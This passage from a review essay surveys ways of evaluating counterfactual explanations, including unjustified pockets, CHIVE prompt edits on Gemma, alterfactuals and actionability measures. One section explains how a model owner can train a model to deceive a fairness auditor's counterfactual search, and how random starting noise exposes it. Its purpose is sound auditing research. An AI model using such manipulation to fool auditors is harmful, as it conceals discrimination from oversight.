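The share of inputs near a pocket overstates the risk. Two in five flowers were near one, but the pockets were so small that a search would rarely land in them.

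Laugel and colleagues then tried three counterfactual methods on the inputs most at risk, where at least a quarter of the nearby counterfactuals were unjustified. On the house price and reoffending data, between 84 and 100 per cent of the counterfactuals they produced were justified. The lowest figure, 63 per cent, comes from the iris data, where the first test had found so little risk that very few flowers can have met that threshold. These results suggest that the problem affects a minority of explanations.

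Growing Spheres, which looks for the nearest input with a different label, had the lowest or joint lowest share of justified results on every dataset, though the gaps were mostly small. Laugel and colleagues suggest that a method can improve its chances of reaching a supported region by accepting a more distant counterfactual.

The test needs the training data, which a refused applicant will not have, and Laugel and colleagues designed it for tables with few columns. The test is unnecessary for some models. Logistic regression, for example, divides the inputs with a single flat boundary, so isolated pockets cannot form.

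### Models built to mislead an auditor

The failures described so far are accidental, but *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) shows that a model's owner can also cause one deliberately. The paper considers an auditor who checks for discrimination by comparing how far the refused members of two groups are from their counterfactuals. Many search methods start at the original input and make small changes that improve a combined score for closeness and the desired output, stopping when no small change improves it further. They can miss a much closer counterfactual if reaching it means first passing through inputs that score worse.

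Slack and colleagues trained models so that an auditor's search finds counterfactuals at similar distances for both groups. If the model's owner makes a tiny change to the favoured group's inputs before the search, it finds much closer counterfactuals for that group. In their illustration, the owner changes a man's age by half a year.

The largest effect was in a model that predicts violent crime in US communities. With the search that Wachter and colleagues proposed, the average distance to a counterfactual was 35.7 for communities with a black majority and 35.3 for the others, which looks fair. After the tiny change, the distance for the other communities fell to 1.8, about a twentieth of what it had been. The manipulated model was almost as accurate as an ordinary one, at 80.9 per cent compared with 81.2 per cent. On German credit data, four search methods found counterfactuals for men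 about half as far away after the change.

Asking whether the counterfactuals look realistic would not expose the manipulation. They were about as typical of real cases as those from an ordinary model. (The text of the paper describes them as slightly more typical, and a caption as slightly less.)

In this case the auditor relies on a false claim about closeness, because the counterfactual the search returned was far from the closest one. Adding random noise to the search's starting point was the most effective check, cutting the hidden advantage on the crime data from a factor of 20 to 1.2. Slack and colleagues report that this lowers the model's accuracy to 75.3 per cent. However, the loss seems to affect only the manipulated model, because changing where a search starts does not alter a model that hasn't been manipulated.

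An auditor can also restrict the search to fewer features or require a simpler model, although the simpler models in these tests were noticeably less accurate. Methods that can prove they have found the closest counterfactual would address the problem more directly, and Slack and colleagues call for explanations with such guarantees. Their attack assumes the model's owner knows which search the auditor will use. That is realistic where audit rules are public, but the researchers did not test what happens when the owner guesses wrong.

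### Fluent edits from a second model

The most convincing 7 in Altmeyer and colleagues' example came from REVISE, a method that uses a separate generative network to keep its edits realistic. That network has learned what sevens look like, but the classifier may have learned something much cruder. If so, the neat strokes reflect what the generator learned rather than what the classifier relies on.

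To check this, Altmeyer and colleagues recover the classifier's own idea of a 7. They start with random pixels and repeatedly adjust them towards whatever the classifier scores more highly as a 7, with a little noise at each step. Repeating this gives a set of samples Z. The unfaithfulness of a counterfactual x′ is its average distance from them:

unfaithfulness(x′) = (1/|Z|) Σ d(x′, z), summed over every z in Z

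They measure implausibility the same way, but use real sevens from the training data instead of the samples. If a counterfactual is close to the real sevens but far from the classifier's samples, its appearance probably comes from the generator.

Altmeyer and colleagues also built a method, ECCCo, whose counterfactuals are meant to be only as plausible as the classifier permits. Its search lowers much the same quantity that is used to produce the samples, so a good unfaithfulness score is partly a result of the method's design. The score also has a narrower meaning than its name suggests, because its formula leaves out the original image and so cannot show that a particular stroke was the reason for the classifier's first answer.

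A separate language model writes most counterfactuals for text, sometimes without access to the classifier, as with Polyjuice. Kaushik and colleagues trained simple film-review classifiers that treated "horror" as a sign of a bad review. A language model asked to make a review positive would probably replace "dreadful" with "wonderful" and leave "horror" in place. If the output flips, the reader sees a fluent, sensible edit that doesn't show the classifier's reliance on "horror". Altmeyer's sampling is hard to apply to text because words, unlike pixel values, cannot change by small amounts. An auditor who suspects "horror" can replace that word alone and check whether the output changes.

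### One edit, several changes

Replacing one word at a time also guards against confounded edits, which change several things at once and leave it unclear which of them mattered. Freiesleben describes two counterfactuals for a woman refused a loan, identical except that one also changes her gender to male. If she receives that one, she will think gender influences the model even if it doesn't. Searching for the closest counterfactual removes this needless change, which is a sound argument for using closeness as a guide to what a model relies on.

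A small edit may still change more than one factor. Karvonen and colleagues checked for this when testing language models with CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), a largely automated system that finds unexpected behaviour and edits prompts to find the cause. For each behaviour, an AI investigator tries roughly 10 to 15 edits. Another model, without access to the result, then compares the original and edited prompts and flags any edit that changed more than one factor.

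Karvonen and colleagues dropped about 10 per cent of the remaining claims at this step. Sometimes the investigator had deliberately tested several factors together, and sometimes an edit to a long conversation had accidentally changed other parts of it. Since the investigator was trying to isolate causes, the share may well be higher for ordinary counterfactual methods, which are designed only to flip the output.

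### Flips that happen by chance

If a language model makes a certain mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the same prompt, then about 23 per cent of the time, one of two responses to that prompt will contain the mistake and the other will not. A researcher who samples one response before an edit and one after it could easily credit the edit with a change it did not cause.

CHIVE guards against this by collecting 30 responses before and after each edit. A separate model answers a fixed yes-or-no question about each response, such as whether it contains the mistake, and the effect of the edit is the change in the share of yes answers. Karvonen and colleagues count an edit as changing the behaviour if the share moves by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the share moves by at most 15. They exclude edits that fall between these thresholds.

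These thresholds are sensible for samples of this size. For a behaviour that occurs half the time, the difference between two batches of 30 has a standard error of about 13 points, so a change of 15 could easily be noise and a change of 50 almost certainly is not. But the system misses causes of rarer behaviour, because even an edit that eliminates a mistake found in 40 per cent of responses moves the share by only 40 points.

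Repeated sampling does not catch every unstable result. Karvonen and colleagues mention stories in which the protagonist's name changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after minor changes to the prompt. Such a shift could appear in all 30 responses and still be unrelated to the meaning of the edit, because many other rewordings might have produced it.

To find such cases, Karvonen and colleagues describe each edit by its intent, for example "change the athlete to a musician", and have another agent make a new edit from that description. About 90 per cent of the effects recurred. For the model Gemma 3, this check reduced 1,637 claims about the effects of edits to 1,433, and removing confounded edits left 1,294. An earlier filter discarded vague explanations, but its effect is hard to isolate because they balanced the true and false claims at the same stage. AI models apply all these filters, so some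 errors will remain.

### When a small edit finds the cause

With these precautions, a very close edit can be good evidence. For example, one function multiplies a random fraction by "max", rounds down, and adds "min". With max set to 10 and min set to 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually claimed that the highest was 9. Renaming "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" nearly eliminated this mistake.

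The effect of the renaming alone could mean that Gemma does better with short names, or with names that carry no meaning, among other explanations. But the error also occurred with "upper" and "lower" and did not occur with "multiplier" and "offset", which are longer names and do have meanings. Gemma seems to have inferred the range from names that suggest a range, without working through the arithmetic. Identifying this cause required comparing several edits, all of them tiny.

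In another case, a model was asked for a light-hearted comedy but wrote a story of psychological decline. The prompt included the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". Changing it to "I love being accepted", which a user could do in a few seconds, produced a comedy.

CHIVE selects for successes like these because it keeps frequent behaviours with a concrete cause. Karvonen and colleagues also warn that many of the written explanations are probably partly wrong, and they treat only the measured effects of the edits as established. There is no obvious substitute for running the edits, since an AI agent that could use three tools for reading a model's internal activity predicted the effects no better than one that saw only the conversation.

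### Large changes that leave the output alone

A counterfactual highlights what matters to a model but doesn't show what the model ignores. In *Alterfactual Explanations* (2022), Mertes and colleagues proposed a complementary explanation, the alterfactual, which changes irrelevant features as much as possible while keeping the output the same. *Relevant Irrelevance* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that judges whether people are wearing face masks correctly. The alterfactual changes everything in the photograph except the mask, and the classifier's answer stays the same.

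*NOMATTERXAI* (Nguyen, Michels and colleagues, 2025) does the same for text. It ranks the words in a text by how much removing each one lowers the classifier's confidence, then replaces the least important words with opposites. It keeps a replacement only if the label stays the same, the confidence changes by no more than five percentage points, and an encoder gives the old and new texts a similarity of at least 0.8. It found an alterfactual for roughly 70 to 95 per cent of texts, depending on the data and settings.

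In one example, "Your comment makes no sense and is incoherent" becomes "Your comment makes no sense and is coherent". The edit reverses the claim about coherence, yet the new sentence passed the similarity threshold and the classifier's output stayed the same. For online comments, the average similarity was between 0.88 and 0.93. Encoders are poor at detecting opposites, which helps here because the threshold is only meant to keep the topic the same. But it also means that a reversed sentence can score high on similarity whether the model ignores the reversal or changes its output.

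A classifier can be right to ignore a change in meaning. One that detects abuse, for example, has good reason to treat "coherent" and "incoherent" alike. Tests of features that should not matter are more useful. Nguyen and colleagues swapped only gendered words, such as "he" and "she", and found that the more biased a classifier was by a standard measure, the fewer alterfactuals their method could find (a correlation of −0.74). An auditor would not get this information from an ordinary counterfactual.

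They also asked crowd workers which of two classifiers was less biased. For each classifier, workers read a sentence giving the percentage of decisions that stayed the same when the genders changed. The 120 workers who remained after exclusions did better than chance on all three pairs. But the task mostly required comparing two percentages, and the result was clearest for the pair of classifiers with the smallest difference in bias. The study is weak evidence that people can learn much from individual alterfactuals.

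### True of the model, useless to the person

Some edits pass every check on what the model relies on but give the person no advice to follow, such as the changes of race in the law school example. Browne and Swift regard such an edit, for instance a different gender in a hiring decision, as a real explanation even if its only use is to justify disregarding the result. An edit can also work for a person while giving a false impression of the model.

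| Edit | What it suggests about the model | What the person can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| "Hooked on" becomes "love" in a story prompt | Accurate: the phrase changed the story's tone | Make the edit and get a comedy |
| A different gender on a job application | Accurate: the model relies on gender | Complain, but not follow it as advice |
| A loan application in an unjustified pocket | Misleading: no similar real case supports the approval | Get the loan, if the values are within reach and the model stays the same |
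| The distant counterfactual from a manipulated model | Misleading: a much closer one exists | Make a larger change than necessary |

A similarity score cannot distinguish these cases, because the gender edit and the "hooked on" edit are both very small. The checks on the model cannot distinguish them either. Running the hiring model 30 times on each version of the application would confirm that gender changes the decision, but it would not help the applicant get the job.

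## Measures that address actionability directly

A rule that gender cannot change would exclude the gender edit, however small. Several measures of actionability use rules like this, while others use causal models or human ratings. All of them use information that a similarity score lacks, but they face the same tests. They should rank one person's options by how actionable they are, work for comments as well as loans, and remain accurate when a search optimises for them. The evidence for these measures comes from ratings, simulations and calculations, not from following what people did after a real decision.

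### Counting the limits a counterfactual respects

A constraint score is the share of counterfactuals that respect every stated limit. The online catalogue of metrics by Dembinsky and colleagues, hosted by the German research centre DFKI, lists two common kinds of limit: some features cannot change, and others have upper or lower bounds.

Suppose a 41-year-old earns £30,000 and applies for a loan of £12,000. She could earn at most £33,000 and needs to borrow at least £10,000. A search finds five changes that would each get her approved.

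| Change | Limits respected |
|---|---|
| Income of £32,000 | 3 of 3 |
| Income of £31,000 and a loan of £10,000 | 3 of 3 |
| Income of £45,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Loan of £9,000 | 2 of 3 |
| Loan of £11,000 and an age of 38 | 2 of 3 |

Two of the five changes respect every limit, so the score is 40 per cent. Another version takes the harmonic mean of the share of limits that each change respects, which is 0.77 here. Under this version, a change that requires someone to become three years younger can still receive partial credit for the other limits it respects.

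The score separates what she can do from what she can't, but it doesn't rank the two changes that pass. It also depends on who writes the limits. A developer who lists only age would report 80 per cent for the same five changes. Any method that searches only within the limits automatically scores 100 per cent, so the useful figure for such a method is how many applicants get any advice at all.

*Longitudinal Counterfactuals* (2024) argues that such limits are proxies for what a person can achieve. A requirement that counterfactuals resemble real cases is also a proxy, since it only confirms that somebody could be in that position. The paper concludes that the current state of these proxies rules out using counterfactuals for recourse. That conclusion seems too strong for a loan applicant who has set her own limits and only has to ask for a smaller loan.

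### Sorting features by who can change them

*Towards Feasible Counterfactual Explanations* (Salimi, Wiratunga and colleagues, 2023) sorts the 131 features of six public datasets into four categories, each with its own template for wording the advice.

| Category | Features | What the advice tells the person |
|---|---|---|
| Directly changeable | 9 | Change the feature to a given value |
| Changeable through something else, such as discretionary income | 72 | Take steps to change it |
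| Unchangeable but not sensitive | 38 | A different value would have given a better chance |
| Unchangeable and sensitive, such as race | 12 | The feature contributed to the outcome |

Fifty of the 72 indirectly changeable features come from one loan dataset, so the proportions will vary between datasets. Even so, a method that assumes a person can directly change every feature is wrong about most of them.

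Salimi and colleagues then compared these templates with a baseline that treated every feature as changeable. The baseline could produce advice such as changing a student's parents' education to a bachelor's degree. Fifty-four people rated the explanations, each reading two cases from health, education or finance. The new templates scored significantly higher for feasibility in all three domains and for acceptability in health and education. According to the abstract, articulation and sensitivity also improved significantly, but in the results section those differences are not significant.

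The groups were small, with about nine people per version in each domain, and were not randomly assigned. The paper also names a statistical test for paired measurements, although different people read the two versions. The feasibility result is still believable because the baseline contained advice that nobody could follow.

Both groups read descriptions of the same counterfactuals, so a closeness score would have been identical for the two versions. But rewording a counterfactual doesn't fix it. If the decision flips only when the parents' education changes, a student who follows the rest of the advice may get the same result as before.

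Actionability also depends on the person, which a feature's category doesn't capture. One participant objected that switching from owning a home to renting would mean selling the house. The categories hardly help someone whose comment was rejected, since they can directly change every word and the real limit is what they want to say.

### Asking people for their limits

*Introducing User Feedback-Based Counterfactual Explanations (UFCE)* (Suffian, Alonso-Moral and Bogliolo, 2024) lets each person list the features they could change and give a range for each. UFCE narrows those ranges to values found among similar accepted cases, then tries changing one, two or three features at a time.

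They compared it with two existing methods on 50 bank loan cases. DiCE looks for small changes that also differ from one another, and Actionable Recourse is Ustun and colleagues' method. The table gives the share of cases with a feasible counterfactual, meaning one that flips the decision, is not an outlier in the data, and stays within the limits. The width of the limits is a percentage of each feature's median absolute deviation.

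| Method | Limits at 20% | Limits at 60% | Limits at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| UFCE, one feature | 16% | 24% | 38% |
| UFCE, two features | 36% | 58% | 88% |
| UFCE, three features | 60% | 88% | 96% |
| DiCE, given the limits | 30% | 40% | 56% |
| DiCE, not given the limits | 8% | 12% | 16% |
| Actionable Recourse, checked afterwards | 6% | 10% | 16% |

Actionable Recourse found a plausible counterfactual in 49 of the 50 cases at every width, but only 3 to 10 of them met the limits. Resemblance to a real applicant is evidently a poor guide to whether a counterfactual stays within a particular applicant's limits. However, Actionable Recourse was at a disadvantage in this comparison because it was never given the ranges it had to meet.

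Under the tightest limits, UFCE found no feasible counterfactual in 40 per cent of cases, even when it could change three features. An average distance over only the successful cases would leave out those failures.

Suffian and colleagues set these limits themselves, as a fixed share of each feature's spread, rather than collecting them from people. In a second experiment they drew the limits at random, and the three-feature version did just as well, succeeding in 88 per cent of cases on average. The experiments therefore show that the search stays within whatever limits it is given. They did not test whether people can state their limits accurately, and someone who has never asked for a raise may not know how large a raise they could get.

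The same idea could work for text if a writer marked the claims that an edit must keep. But UFCE handles only tabular data, and checking an edit against "keep my objection to the plan" is much harder than checking whether an income is below £33,000.

UFCE chooses which features to change together by their mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one feature reveals about another. Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which feature affects the other. An applicant needs to know this because a raise will probably increase their savings, but adding to their savings with an inheritance won't increase their salary.

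### The cost of acting when features move together

Causal recourse cost, which Karimi and colleagues proposed, charges only for the features a person deliberately changes and leaves the knock-on effects free:

cost = Σ |δᵢ| / Rᵢ, summed over the features the person acts on

Here δᵢ is the change to feature i and Rᵢ is that feature's range. A causal model predicts the resulting values of the other features. For the loan applicant described earlier, with a $75,000 salary, $25,000 in the bank and a savings rate of 30 per cent, the prediction takes three steps.

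1. Work out what is particular to this applicant. Salary accounts for 0.3 × 75,000 = $22,500 of the balance, which leaves $2,500 from elsewhere.
2. Make the change, a $10,000 raise.
3. Recalculate the balance with the $2,500 held fixed. It becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = $28,000.

The lender counts each dollar in the bank five times, so each extra dollar of salary adds $1 directly and $1.50 through savings. A $10,000 raise therefore makes up the applicant's $25,000 shortfall exactly, but the raise needed depends on the savings rate. If this applicant would save only 10 per cent of a raise, each extra dollar adds $1.50 in total and the raise has to be about $16,700. An applicant with that savings rate who relied on the original figure would get the $10,000 raise, reapply and be refused.

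The causal model also has to represent how an action combines with existing habits. Suppose the applicant gets a $4,000 raise and a $3,000 gift. If the gift adds to the usual saving, the balance reaches $29,200 and the total is $225,000, so the lender approves. If the causal model instead fixes the balance at $28,000 after the gift, it predicts a total of $219,000 and a refusal. Karimi and colleagues allow both kinds of action and say the choice should depend on what the feature means. An insulin injection adds to what the body is already doing, while a climate-controlled greenhouse cancels the effect of altitude on temperature.

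Their framework can also express conditions that a fixed list of permitted features misses. For example, a patient might be able to have heart surgery only after treatment has brought their blood pressure under control. The framework does not yet handle a single action that changes several features at once, such as moving to a better-paid job.

Karimi and colleagues prove that, given a correct causal model, the least-effort action found this way never requires more effort than one taken from the nearest counterfactual. The proof assumes that no hidden factor influences several features at once and that the equations are fully known. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) notes that such models are often unknown in practice, so developers have to estimate them from data or define them with experts. A search for the least-effort action could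 then select one that seems to require little effort only because the estimated model overstates its benefits.

This measure still best fits the payroll applicant's problem, in which job title changes along with experience. It is less useful to someone writing a comment, who can change each word independently. In a CV, the causal relations are between facts about the applicant's life, and someone would have to extract those facts from the text before modelling them.

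### Checking counterfactuals against known causes

A causal model can also serve to grade counterfactuals that other methods have produced. *Semantic Meaningfulness* (2023) proposes two scores for how well counterfactuals reflect real-world relations, and provides datasets whose causal structure is known. It tested nine established methods, and none of the non-causal ones produced meaningful counterfactuals consistently. ("Semantic" here refers to causal relations in the world and has nothing to do with embeddings.)

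Checks like these would catch a counterfactual CV that adds ten years of experience but leaves the date of birth unchanged. They require the true causal relations, which are rarely available for free text, so their use is mostly limited to benchmarks.

Agreement with causal relations also differs from actionability. A counterfactual in which the applicant inherited a fortune could respect every causal relation, yet the applicant could not act on it. Conversely, a strict check might reject a $5,000 gift that the applicant's parents could readily give, because the gift breaks the usual link between salary and savings.

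*Evaluating counterfactual explanations using Pearl's counterfactual method* (2023) argues against requiring counterfactual explanations to preserve causal relations, because methods generate the explanations from the machine learning model, which need not take causal structure into account. This objection is fair for an auditor, but a loan applicant has to act in a world where the causal relations hold.

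### Language models that imitate raters

People can judge feasibility without a causal model, but asking them is expensive. *Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Domnich, Välja and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 100 studies on counterfactual methods, which found that only 21 per cent included any evaluation by users and 7 per cent used one to compare methods. The paper tests whether a language model could stand in for human raters.

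They averaged 196 people's answers about the 30 scenarios described earlier into 240 ratings, eight for each scenario, and sorted these into low, medium and high. Without any training on the ratings, GPT-4 classified 63 per cent of one test set correctly and 58 per cent of another, compared with the third that guessing would get right.

They then trained Llama models on 80 per cent of the ratings and tested them on the rest, splitting the data in two ways. In one split, the training data included other ratings of the test scenarios. In the other, the training data included no ratings of six scenarios used in the test. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model, Llama 3 70B.

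| Rating | Familiar scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| All eight, before training | 57% | 59% |
| All eight, after training | 85% | 81% |
| Satisfaction, after training | 96% | 88% |
| Feasibility, after training | 96% | 67% |
| Trust, after training | 67% | 50% |

Overall accuracy fell only slightly, from 85 to 81 per cent, but accuracy on feasibility, the rating closest to actionability, fell by 29 points to 67 per cent. This is probably because people's ratings of a scenario tend to rise and fall together. A model trained on a scenario's satisfaction and consistency ratings can use them to predict its feasibility rating, but it has no such ratings for a new scenario. The researchers hand-picked only six new scenarios, so 67 per cent is about four right answers out of six, and the true figure could be much higher or lower.

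Domnich and colleagues did not test the models on unseen raters, but they trained separate models to imitate four individuals. These reached 87, 66, 90 and 90 per cent accuracy on familiar scenarios. Each model learned from roughly 190 of the person's answers, far more than a lender could ask of an applicant. Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background, so accuracy on one online panel may not carry over to other people.

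A language model is the easiest of these measures to apply to free text, because it can read a comment and an edit as they are. It could also take a description of the person into account, and so treat two applicants with identical CVs differently. But these scenarios described changes to features in words, so a model that rates them well may not rate edits to a comment well. Models newer than Llama 3 would need the same check.

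The model also learns to predict only perceived actionability. Domnich and colleagues warn that optimising explanations for the model's scores could raise the scores without improving the explanations. They nonetheless suggest using the model within the process that generates counterfactuals, which would directly test how serious that danger is. A separate group of human raters should judge the results.

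### Choosing what would surprise an auditor

Polyjuice (2021), the sentence-rewriting program, can choose among its rewrites without considering how close they are to the original. It uses scores for how much each word matters to the classifier to estimate how much a rewrite should change the output, then prefers rewrites where the actual change is very different from the estimate.

Suppose the word scores suggest that replacing "stupid" in the council comment should cut the filter's probability of rejection by 60 percentage points. If replacing it with "needless" cuts the probability by only 5 points, the gap is 55 points and the rewrite is surprising. An auditor would learn that the scores give a false picture of the filter, but the person who wrote the comment would learn only that this edit doesn't work.

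Selecting examples by surprise requires the model's output and a set of word scores, but no information about any person. It suits free text well. Maximising surprise alone might produce garbled sentences that surprise an auditor for uninteresting reasons, so the candidates must also be fluent. The natural way to validate this method is to test whether auditors who see surprising examples get better at predicting the model, not whether anyone could act on the examples.

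### What similarity can still check

For text, most of these measures leave a gap that an encoder can partly fill. In another part of their work, Salimi and colleagues had 33 students write advice for refused loan applicants and compared it with advice generated from simple templates. Advice from students who had seen only a table and a chart shared 7 per cent of its wording with the templates, but an encoder rated the similarity at 55 per cent. For students who had read the templates, the figures were 23 and 70 per cent. The encoder could detect that two passages were about the same thing even when they shared few words.

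Salimi and colleagues go further and call this resemblance a reliable measure of whether the students' advice was plausible, because the templates were factually correct. It is less reliable than they claim, since a wrong amount in the advice might barely change the encoder's similarity score. A low score is more informative because it can indicate that an answer is off topic.

Similarity should also fall sharply when a counterfactual generator replaces the payroll applicant's CV with an accountant's, or turns a complaint about the council into praise for a restaurant. A developer could discard such edits by setting a minimum similarity score for each kind and length of text, then rank the rest with other measures. Evidence precision, the share of edits that fall in passages people marked as relevant, could help show whether the remaining edits are in sensible places.

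Both edits to the council comment would pass the similarity check, because neither "needless" nor "not" changes the subject. A language model or a human reader could then check whether each version still opposes the plan, and reject the one with "not". If several edits passed both checks, the author could pick the one they were willing to post.
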